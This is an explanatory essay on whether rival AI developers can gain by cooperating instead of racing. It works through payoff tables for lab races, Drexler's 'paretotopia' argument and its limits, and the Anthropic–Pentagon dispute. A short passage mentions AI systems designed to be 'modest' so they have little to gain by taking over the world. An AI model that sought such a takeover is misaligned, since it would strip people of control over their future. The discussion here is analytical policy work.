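# Can rival AI developers and those they serve all gain? Paretotopia, bargaining and the AI race

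## Who are the parties, and when is their contest zero-sum?

An AI race is a competition in which several companies or states each try to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before the others do. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and analysts who write about states usually mean the United States and China. Coming first could bring new markets, military advantages and influence over standards. Moving fast could also mean testing less, and a serious failure in a powerful enough system would hurt the winner along with everyone else. So the rivals have opposing interests over who wins, but they would all lose from a failure that destroyed the benefits they are competing for.

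People disagree about how much room this leaves for a deal. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler argues that AI could make possible a "paretotopia", his word for a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Others expect a fight for first place that no agreement can stop. Comparing these views requires knowing who the parties to a deal would be and what each could gain or lose.

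### Principals, developers and AI systems

The parties to the AI race fall into three layers, though writers often treat a company or a country as a single player. Principals are the people or bodies on whose behalf someone else acts, such as a company's owners, a government or a user. Developers are the companies or state projects that build advanced AI. The AI systems themselves carry out tasks for developers and their customers, often with nobody watching each step.

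"Principal" comes from the economics of delegation, where a principal gives work to an "agent". *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea to AI. Delegation is useful because the agent has more skill, knowledge or time than the principal. The agent needs some freedom to use these, but that freedom causes trouble when the two want different things. Economists usually take an employee's goals as given and look for incentives, such as a well-designed contract. With an AI system, the problem is to give it suitable goals in the first place.

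An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment with the operator's goals from social alignment with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model works, but political polarization rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. The model is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The same could happen in a race, where a system that does what one developer wants makes that developer a stronger competitor but does not by itself settle the developer's conflicts with its rivals.

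Developers also have conflicts with those they serve. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), in late February 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to open its Claude models more widely to the military or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic still refused to allow the models' use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

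The government argued that a supplier's rules could get in the way of a military operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority cited the risk that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A month before the appeals court's ruling, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

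Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors contacted people in the Trump administration to calm the dispute, and some complained that chief executive Dario Amodei had antagonized officials he should have cultivated. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's stand, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected it to win more in supporters than it lost in contracts, and thought Amodei was right even if it didn't. The contract was worth roughly 1% of annual revenue, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

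The public leaned towards the company. Nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters in the Change Research poll sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey report from a Washington think tank, 53% of respondents would let AI companies rule out uses like these, while 29% wanted the military to have full access.

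When two AI developers make a deal, each company's owners, officials, staff and customers may want different things from it, so a deal that suits both chief executives may not suit everyone else. Anthropic has more legal room than most companies to make decisions its shareholders dislike. Its board may weigh a decision's wider effects alongside their financial interests, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. But these groups' interests could differ in much the same way at a company without that latitude.

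### What a deal can and cannot improve

OpenAI gained from Anthropic's trouble. It signed its own classified agreement with the Pentagon, and the State Department switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. Yet an OpenAI policy official said in March that her company was working to get the designation removed, Reuters reported. The two companies were competing for customers but shared an interest in how the government treats AI suppliers.

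In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a contest is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Competition for the State Department's business is close to zero-sum when considered alone, because Anthropic loses whatever business OpenAI gets. Dividing any fixed total is also zero-sum.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. In a zero-sum contest, every outcome is Pareto-efficient because neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. But a Pareto-efficient outcome isn't necessarily a good one, since an outcome in which one company owns everything can be Pareto-efficient.

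The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal, and a sensible party turns down any offer worth less to it than that. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party gains by changing only its own. The parties can be stuck in an equilibrium even when every one of them would gladly leave it if the others did too.

### A race between two labs

In an example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. Each lab can be careful or cut corners on safety.

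If both labs are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one cuts corners, it moves faster and wins 70% of the time, but the risk rises to 15%. That lab expects 0.7 × 0.85 × 100 = 59.5, and its careful rival expects 0.3 × 0.85 × 100 = 25.5. If both cut corners, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 25%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5. In the table, Lab A's figure comes first.

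| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 47.5, 47.5 | 25.5, 59.5 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | 59.5, 25.5 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Lab A does better by cutting corners whether Lab B is careful (59.5 against 47.5) or cuts corners too (37.5 against 25.5). The same is true for B, so both cut corners and each expects 37.5, although each would expect 47.5 if both were careful.

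This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the research organization RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

The labs' contest is not zero-sum. Their combined payoff is 95 when both are careful, 85 when only one is and 75 when neither is, because the prize survives less often when labs cut corners. If both would cut corners without a deal (the disagreement point), agreeing to be careful is a Pareto improvement worth 10 to each lab.

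Payments between the labs would make more outcomes possible. Without payments, the lopsided outcome of 59.5 against 25.5 is Pareto-efficient, since any change would hurt the lab that is ahead. But if both labs agreed to be careful and the weaker one paid the other 15, they would have 62.5 and 32.5, and both would be better off.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the standard account of why a lab that takes care might lose the lead. A company can speed up by spending less on safety, security and evaluation, which pushes its competitors to do the same. In the extreme case of this "race to the bottom", winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

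In the next example, corner-cutting is more dangerous. The risk is 35% when one lab does it and 45% when both do, and everything else stays the same.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 47.5, 47.5 | 19.5, 45.5 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | 45.5, 19.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

If its rival is careful, a lab now does better by being careful too (47.5 against 45.5). With these odds of winning, this holds once the risk from a single corner-cutter passes about 32%. Against a rival that cuts corners, a lab still does better by cutting them as well (27.5 against 19.5). There are therefore two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both cut corners, and both labs prefer the first.

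Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will help goes after a hare. The doubt need not be large. In the second table, being careful is the better bet only if a lab thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to be careful. A lab that is 75% sure can expect to do better by cutting corners, even though it would much prefer that both labs be careful and believes its rival would too.

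The results in both tables depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster leaves each lab with nothing. The loser of the race also gets nothing, so a lab that expects to lose has no reason to fear a disaster. If a disaster also caused each lab an extra loss of more than 120, care would be the best choice in the first game whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

### Which game is the AI race?

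Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the first label in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international way to slow development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing and rejects it, partly on the ground that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thinking at most or all tasks.)

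Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the answer depends on a few quantities. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag-hunt coordination game when it is smaller. If x is 0.3, A must exceed B by more than five times c for a country to gain by accelerating while its rival keeps to the baseline pace.

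*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar result from how bad a catastrophe would be. Its model sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, pausing is the better choice when the rival also pauses and the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect these thresholds, but the greater it is, the more confidence each side needs in the other. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing might value victory so highly that the threshold rises again.

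There is also no dilemma if both sides would rather race than both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-player game in which, if unsafe development carried no risk of losing everything, players would earn 68 each by always developing unsafely and 59 each by always playing safe. Game theorists call the payoff ordering in its single rounds Deadlock. Both players do better under joint restraint only when the risk exceeds about 13%.

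Nobody has measured the real quantities, and the players act on their beliefs about them. Two governments that both think the danger is slight will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or in Deadlock, even if the danger is great. Payoffs also differ between the layers. Shareholders who would own part of the prize may see a race as worth running, while citizens who would own none of it, and would suffer in a disaster, prefer care in every cell of both tables. A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms over time, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

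In the first table, a deal raises each lab's payoff from 37.5 to 47.5, a joint gain of 20. Real rivals would first have to establish whether any such surplus exists. They would also have to want a share of it. A lab whose leaders care only about their margin over the other lab gains nothing from this deal, because both payoffs rise equally, and if both labs are like that, their contest is zero-sum. Even if both want the surplus, they may not be able to trust each other to stay careful after signing, because a lab that breaks the deal could get 59.5 instead of 47.5.

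## How could abundance make sharing better than winning?

In the race between two labs, the prize was worth 100 whatever the labs agreed, and a deal only made it more likely to survive. Drexler's case for cooperation is about a prize that grows. If advanced AI multiplied the world's resources many times over, a fair share would be worth so much that trying to take nearly everything would be a bad bet.

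Drexler made this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, and more carefully in a 2024 essay with the same title. In both, Drexler supposes that resources could grow about a thousandfold within the period leaders plan for, and that each further unit would be worth less to its owner than the one before. A party that tried to grab most of the gains would provoke a conflict and might lose them. Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division the others find reasonably fair.

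### Why might resources grow so fast?

AI can automate more and more of the tasks that make up research and development, including the development of AI. In the talk, Drexler expected this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a range of AI systems that together could do any task, including creating new services. Using these services for design and manufacturing would greatly expand what the world can produce. Drexler gives the factor of 1,000 only as an example and does not derive it, but much of the argument holds with a smaller one.

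The speed of growth matters as much as its size. The 2024 essay puts typical world economic growth at around 3.5% a year. At that rate, output takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, which is longer than anyone plans for. Drexler thinks AI could fit the whole expansion within a single planning horizon, so leaders would face it as one choice.

All this presupposes AI that people can control. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, Drexler defends this as a working assumption. He argues that if people cannot steer superintelligent AI, no other plan matters, so planners should assume they can and reason backward from success to what it would require. This is a sensible way to find options, but it doesn't help a government judge how likely the abundance is, which it also has to do when deciding whether to race.

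### What is a larger share worth?

Suppose two parties, A and B, start with half a unit of resources each. Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, a simple way to express diminishing returns. On this measure every doubling adds the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If the total grows by a factor M and a party ends up with a share s of it, the party's gain is

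ln(sM ÷ 0.5) = ln M + ln 2s

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term depends only on growth and the second only on the share. If the total doesn't grow, A gains 0.59 by moving from half to 90% and B loses 1.61. B loses more than A gains, but their interests are still directly opposed.

Drexler draws the cases of 50% and thousandfold growth as curves. In numbers, with tenfold growth added between them, they look like this:

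| Total resources | Gain from half | Gain from 90% | Gain from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

If two parties start with equal shares and the total grows by 50%, one that takes 90% of the new total leaves the other much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party with only a tenth has 200 times what it started with. That party breaks even when the total grows fivefold, because a tenth of the new total then equals half of the old one.

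In the talk, Drexler compared taking 90% of the total with taking all of the growth, when two parties each start with half a unit. If resources grow by half, taking all of the growth is better for the other party, which at least keeps what it had. If they grow a thousandfold, taking all of the growth still leaves the other party with half a unit, while taking 90% of the total leaves it with 100 units.

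Increasing a share from half to 90% adds 0.59 in every row, so on a logarithmic measure, abundance does not make a larger share less valuable. Drexler writes that the difference becomes "relatively small", and it does shrink relative to the gain from taking half. The extra 0.59 is more than that whole gain with 50% growth, but less than a tenth of it with thousandfold growth.

### What would a grab put at risk?

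A party that could safely take 90% would still prefer to, but the more growth there is to share, the more it risks by trying. Suppose A can either accept half or try for 90%, and a failed attempt forfeits the growth and leaves A with its original half unit. If A values resources logarithmically, then with 50% growth it should try only if its chance of success is above 0.41 ÷ 0.99, or about 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 6.91 ÷ 7.50, or about 92%.

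Conflict could also destroy some of what the parties already have. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible outcome. If failure destroys nine tenths of A's current holdings, A loses a further 2.30. The table gives the chance of success that a grab needs under this assumption and two others.

| Total resources | Failure leaves A where it started | Failure costs A nine tenths of its holdings | Failure leaves A with 10% of the new total |
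|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 82% | 73% |
| 10 times | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 94% | 73% |

When growth is modest, the damage from conflict raises the required chance from 41% to 82%. With thousandfold growth, it adds only two percentage points, because most of the loss comes from losing the expansion. Tenfold growth has much of the same effect as thousandfold growth, so a reader who doubts the larger figure need not reject the argument.

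The last column fits Drexler's argument less well. If the loser still gets a tenth of the enlarged total, a grab needs a 73% chance of success to be worthwhile, however large the growth is. Abundance discourages a grab only if a failed grab endangers the abundance. Drexler does weigh a larger share against the risk of losing the expansion in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of his later essays that was online by January 2026. That risk is clear in a war between states or a race that ends in an AI disaster, but less clear in ordinary commercial competition, where the company that comes second may still operate in a far richer world.

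These figures also assume that the deal is certain to deliver. Distrust can undo most of the effect of abundance. If A thinks an agreement to share has only an even chance of holding and producing the growth, a grab with thousandfold growth needs a 46% chance of success instead of 92%.

### Why aim for a division that others find fair?

Drexler told the conference that "greed brings risk". A party that reaches for 90% gives everyone else a reason to oppose it, and is more likely to find support if it aims for something reasonably fair. With abundance, parties also lose less when they disagree about what is fair. With thousandfold growth, a party that thinks it deserves half but settles for 40% gains 6.68 instead of 6.91.

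But the same arithmetic also gives the other side less reason to resist. Suppose A demands 90% of a thousandfold expansion and offers B the rest. B gains 5.30 by accepting. If B instead fights for half, and losing would leave it where it started, it needs a 77% chance of winning to justify the fight. A B that weighed only its expected gains would often accept the 10%, and A, knowing this, might demand the 90%.

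Greed is therefore risky only if B cares about something besides its own resources. B may resent the division, or fear what A would do with so much more. Foresight Institute's *SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter from a book on voluntary cooperation, describes such resentment in Bob, who turns down a deal that would benefit him because Alice's gain seems too unfair. Such feelings can deter A from demanding too much, but they can also lead B to reject a generous but unequal offer.

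Drexler doesn't ask for equality. In the talk, the billionaires of the future remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people "only have orbital spacecraft". The 2024 essay defines a paretotopia as a future in which almost everyone is much better off, though a few people may lose. A Pareto improvement, by contrast, can be tiny but must leave no one worse off. Drexler also sets aside the upheaval that powerful technology would bring in any case, and compares futures only by the resources people would have in them.

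The essay argues that abundance favors sharing partly because people can satisfy some desires completely, after which more resources add nothing. Many valuable goods, such as software and knowledge, are also non-rivalrous, so one person's use leaves no less for others. Drexler concedes that status limits the argument and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

### Why does it matter where people look from?

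Drexler doubts that people value vast wealth logarithmically. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines somebody with $100,000 a year to spend, and compares the difference between $100,000 and $200,000 with the difference between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic formula values the two equally because each is a doubling, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. If so, the constant 0.59 overstates how much a larger share of enormous wealth tempts someone who isn't rich yet.

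He concludes that how much people value an outcome depends on the position from which they view it. The example doesn't quite establish this, because a fixed formula with faster diminishing returns would explain the same preference. For instance, if the value of resources Q were −1/Q, a grab at thousandfold growth would need a 99.96% chance of success to be worthwhile if failure left A at its starting point.

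The two explanations predict the same choice today but different behavior afterwards. If returns diminish fast, a party that accepted half should still be content once it is rich. If perspective is what matters, as Drexler thinks, an agreement is easier to reach, but newly rich parties may come to want another doubling as much as people want one now. They would then have a reason to reopen the deal.

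In the footnote, Drexler also says that the argument depends on the parties facing what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. Seventeen successive increases of 50% would also multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but a party that considers only the next increase faces the easy gamble each time, with a required chance of 41%. The Foresight Institute chapter takes a more gradual view of progress. Its "paretotropism" is the tendency of a civilization to grow towards outcomes that are better for everyone through many separate voluntary deals, as a plant grows towards light. Drexler's parties have to foresee the abundance and agree on shares before it arrives, which is why he says that the prospects must be "understood in advance".

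### How could leaders come to take abundance seriously?

In 2018 hardly any policymaker was planning for such growth. Drexler described the problem using the Overton window, the range of ideas a community takes seriously at a given time. He called a technology "credible" if policymakers accepted it and "realistic" if physics and engineering allowed it. For the future he had in mind, he thought no technology was both.

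His solution was to talk about "plausible" technologies, less exotic versions that pose the same kinds of opportunities and risks and so call for the same kinds of policies. The talk offered several pairs:

| What Drexler considers realistic | What people could already discuss |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Extensive use of advanced AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Automation that spreads quickly and threatens jobs |
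| Energy on the scale of the solar system, around 10²⁶ watts | Very cheap solar power, with enough to spare for removing carbon from the air |
| Materials from across the solar system | More efficient use of resources, and perhaps asteroid mining |
| Defences that no attack can overcome | Defences that are better than today's |

An official who would dismiss everything in the left-hand column can still work on the right-hand one. A policy for sharing the gains from cheap energy might then be adapted to share much larger gains.

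Drexler wanted this work to happen in what diplomats call track two, informal talks among people who are not negotiating for their governments. Participants would explore policies that official "track one" diplomacy could not yet consider, draft agreements, and get their ideas into institutions' contingency plans for unlikely events. The policies would have to be acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires, and also make the rural poor well off. The people drafting them would need to understand each group's concerns in its own language.

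Then they would wait for events to give "a hard shove" that discredited business as usual, which Drexler expected to happen eventually. If the drafts were ready, and each institution knew that the others knew about them, leaders would have an alternative. He suggested that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to governments that all expected great abundance.

However, a shock might not push leaders towards sharing. A government persuaded by evidence that AI will multiply resources will also see how much a winner could take. It may race harder unless it believes that trying to seize those resources would probably fail and could destroy the gains.

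### How did the argument change after 2018?

Drexler, formerly at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to his *About the Author* page. He returned to the idea in 2024 in a series of essays called *AI Prospects*. Its introduction describes a tension that runs through the later work: competition leaves little room for choice in the near term, but AI will greatly widen what is possible later.

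In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from December 2024, Drexler accepts that governments will keep competing for now, and calls proposals to reverse current trends unrealistic. He asks for plans that would let governments change course late in the race but before a crisis. In his scenario, studies and unofficial talks come first. Growing danger then forces governments to reconsider, and they use the earlier work in formal negotiations. They adopt defensive systems that each side can verify, and reach a stable balance. AI would help by finding deals too complex for people to work out on their own.

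The pressure to change course now comes mainly from uncertainty. Drexler argues that no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what military capabilities its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. With thousandfold growth, a grab is better than sharing only if it has at least a 92% or 94% chance of success, and deep uncertainty should stop anybody from being that sure.

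Waiting makes a grab more attractive, though. If resources have already grown a hundredfold and only a tenfold increase remains, the chance of success needed to justify a grab falls from 92% to 80%. A late change of course works best when AI is powerful enough to persuade leaders but most of the material growth has yet to happen. That period could be short. Drexler thinks military forces might realistically make the transition within months.

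In *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025), Drexler assigns payoffs to two great powers that each choose cooperation or domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either could end up with 100 or −100. Drexler bases the small gap between 95 and 100 on the paretotopian argument, and admits in a note that the gap may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

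According to Drexler, informed and rational states that trust each other would choose to cooperate, but his own payoffs don't quite support this. A state that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 5 more by seeking domination than by cooperating. If the rival seeks domination, a state that competes gets an average of 0 at even odds, while one that cooperates gets −100. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation to defect is small.

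A small temptation to seek domination is easier to remove. If a bid for domination against a cooperative rival had more than a 2.5% chance of leaving the bidder with −100, cooperation would be the better reply, and the game would become a stag hunt. Drexler relies on AI-designed defences to make such bids fail. He thinks the main obstacle is that leaders don't believe in these defences, so they never seriously consider mutual cooperation.

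The "coercion" in the title is pressure on a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Drexler borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threatening a punishment, which may also hurt the side that carries it out, and warning of something that will happen anyway. A state that recognizes the danger first can warn its rival that an unrestrained arms race could destroy them both. Such a warning may be more believable and less provocative than a threat.

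*Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together 27 articles. Drexler used the AI model Claude to identify and summarize their core, then steered the revisions and edited the result. It keeps the thousandfold example, with a note limiting it to logarithmic value, very large gains and one large move. Under these conditions, according to the note, the marginal value of a greater share diminishes. On a purely logarithmic measure, that value diminishes only relative to the total gain, because going from half to 90% always adds 0.59. Drexler also says more clearly than in the 2018 talk that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

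### What does Drexler leave unexplored?

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an admirer, calls Drexler's approach "strategic judo". Drexler wants to shape the situation so that powerful people push towards a good outcome themselves, rather than trying to push them towards it.

Cotton-Barratt then lists questions that Drexler writes little about, while granting that Drexler touches on several of them. Very large models may leave only a few developers able to compete, and it isn't clear how concentrated the economy would become. People may want autonomous AI agents even if they could manage without them. Cotton-Barratt also asks which effects of AI will come first, how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong, where action would have the most influence, and which concrete steps would lead towards a paretotopian world or away from it.

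Concentration matters for the calculations above because they give the two parties equal holdings and let them divide everything between them. If a few developers controlled the expansion, people outside the deal might have nothing to bargain with. They could still end up richer, but only if the parties chose to include them.

Some readers doubt that Drexler is a reliable guide to the future. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter pointed to forecasts for 2026 that seven futurists had made in 1995. Drexler came last, having expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, the revival of cryonically frozen people and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. Cotton-Barratt replied that Drexler's strength is reasoning about which technologies are possible, not when they will arrive, and that being wrong by a factor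 of two would still be impressive. The critic was confident that no more than one of the forecasts would come true in the next thirty years.

Drexler now makes few forecasts with dates, and the arithmetic of sharing doesn't depend on his record. But his strategy requires leaders to believe in the expansion before it happens, and one of the failed forecasts was for such an expansion. The order of AI's effects could matter even more. If AI brings a decisive military advantage before visible abundance, leaders will have to choose between sharing and winning while the wealth to be shared is still only a prediction.

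## Which goals does abundance fail to satisfy?

Drexler's case depends on diminishing returns, but some goals don't have them. Someone with linear preferences values each further unit of a resource as much as the first. An example is someone who wants as many planets as possible to follow a particular religion. Returns can even increase. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. That agent would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe than a guarantee of half.

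Suppose again that A can accept half of an enlarged total or try for 90%, and that if it tries and fails, it is left with the half unit it started with. The table shows the chance of success above which trying for 90% is the better choice.

| Value of Q units of resources | Total grows 1.5 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² (increasing returns) | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Q (linear) | 29% | 53% | 56% |
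| ln Q (Drexler's assumption) | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| −1/Q (faster diminishing returns) | 53% | 95% | 99.96% |

Growth makes the grab less attractive in every row, but with linear preferences the chance of winning needed to justify it never rises above five ninths, or about 56%. A government that gave itself a 70% chance of winning an AI race would share if its preferences were logarithmic, but with linear preferences it would race however much abundance grew.

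The risk of losing what it already has wouldn't stop A either if its preferences are linear. If a failed grab left A with nothing, the figure for thousandfold growth would barely change, because half a unit is trivial next to the 900 A hopes to win. If A's preferences are logarithmic, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a grab would be worth trying only if it were certain to succeed.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes an argument like Drexler's in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He says that the United States should want to share power and benefits, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. To a party with linear preferences, the two are worth the same. The argument therefore depends on the shape of the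 parties' preferences at levels of wealth that nobody has yet experienced.

### Does wealth make people easier to satisfy?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people who become millions of times richer will soon run out of ordinary things to buy, and will then spend nearly everything on whichever of their goals they can still advance by spending more.

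Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor give a numerical example of a similar case in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They imagine someone who gets quickly diminishing returns from basic goods and constant returns from simulated copies of themselves. This person spends the first $400 on basics and the rest on copies, so with only $400 they would show no sign of linear preferences. But if they could choose between a guaranteed $400,000 and a gamble on $720,000, they would need a 56% chance of winning to take the gamble, the same as someone whose preferences were linear from the first dollar.

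Drexler's point that people can satisfy some desires completely is true of food and housing. But they can then use their remaining resources to pursue desires that have no limit, which need not be noble. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or who want more and more shrines to their own image. MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds people who collect galaxies "like stamps". People whose ideology calls for arranging as much of the universe as possible in a particular way have the same kind of preference, whether their aim is worship or the greatest possible total of happiness.

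Such goals might also gain ground over time. People who don't discount the future save more, so their share of wealth grows. People with diminishing returns to wealth dislike risk, and Davidson and colleagues expect them to sell uncertain claims on distant resources to people who don't mind risk. All this is speculative, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that very few people now want anything on a cosmic scale. They estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. This suggests that riches don't make people generous, but it is little evidence of how much more those billionaires would risk to get richer.

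AI systems also have goals, and developers may have some choice over them. MacAskill lists "modesty" among the possible approaches to AI safety. A modest system is averse to risk, or soon reaches the most value it can get, so it has little to gain by taking over the world. But it could still serve a person or group with more ambitious goals.

### Can growth satisfy a wish for status or power?

Status depends on comparison, so if A cares only about its share of the total, growth is worth nothing to it. Any increase in A's share reduces B's, so their contest stays zero-sum however rich they become. If failure left the shares equal, A would try for 90% however low its chance of success. If failure instead gave B the 90%, A would still try if its chance of success were better than even.

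Most people who want status also want to live well. Suppose A judges outcomes by adding the logarithm of its own resources to the logarithm of the ratio between its resources and B's. A grab is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 13% with 50% growth, or above 71% with thousandfold growth. Abundance therefore still discourages A from attempting a grab, though less than it would discourage a party that ignores status, whose threshold with thousandfold growth is 92%.

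In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that the rich could stay ahead while everyone lived well. That should reassure people who are content with their present rank, but it offers less to two AI developers that both want to be first, since only one can be.

A wish for power over others is harder to accommodate, because A's success then consists in B being unable to refuse. In the 2018 talk, Drexler suggests that people object to others' wealth and security because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. The defensive systems he hopes for would put domination out of reach without removing the wish for it, so a party that hoped to dominate would have a reason to stop its rivals from building them. (A party may also seek power only out of fear of a stronger rival, which is a different problem.)

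The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could weaken ordinary people's bargaining power, doubts that abundance will ease rivalry, arguing that neither greed nor competitive pressure has a natural stopping point. It notes that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply while the world has been richer than ever. Drexler could answer that the world has never faced a thousandfold expansion within one planning period. It is harder to dismiss the essays' warning that people who live comfortably but have no power depend on the continued goodwill of the powerful. Anyone left out of a deal between developers would be in the same position.

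### Do companies want more than their owners do?

A company that maximizes profit values its billionth dollar as much as its first, even if none of its owners does. Tomasik's everyday example is insurance. An insurer is nearly indifferent to risking a few million dollars, while its customers would pay to avoid much smaller risks. This difference makes insurance worth buying and selling.

Owners who value each extra dollar less as they get richer may still want their company to gamble. An investor with 1% of their savings in an AI developer loses little if it fails. Over so small a range, even logarithmic utility is almost linear, so the investor cares mostly about the average return. Holding shares in many companies also protects the investor against one company's bad luck.

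Diversification doesn't protect owners if one company's failed grab prevents the whole economy from expanding, because all their shares miss out on the growth together. The owners then have good reason to want restraint. But a manager whose job is to maximize the value of one company won't count the damage to the owners' other investments, and may take a risk that nearly all of them would reject.

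### What can parties with different values trade?

Even parties with linear preferences can gain from a deal if they want different things. Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, imagines a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, in which the winner takes control of everything humanity could reach. One faction needs the energy of stars to simulate happy minds, while the other needs the metal in planets to make paperclips.

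As an invented example, suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The first faction values each star at 9 and each planet at 1, and the second does the reverse.

| Outcome | Value to the first faction | Value to the second faction |
|---|---|---|
| They race with even odds and the winner takes everything | 500 | 500 |
| They split the stars and the planets equally | 500 | 500 |
| The first takes the stars and the second takes the planets | 900 | 900 |

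An equal split is no better than the race, because a party with linear preferences doesn't mind the risk. The swap gives each faction 400 more, since each gives up what it values less. A faction offered an equal split would race for everything if its chance of winning were above 50%, but if offered the swap, it would race only if its chance were above 90%. A difference in values can thus discourage racing in much the same way as diminishing returns.

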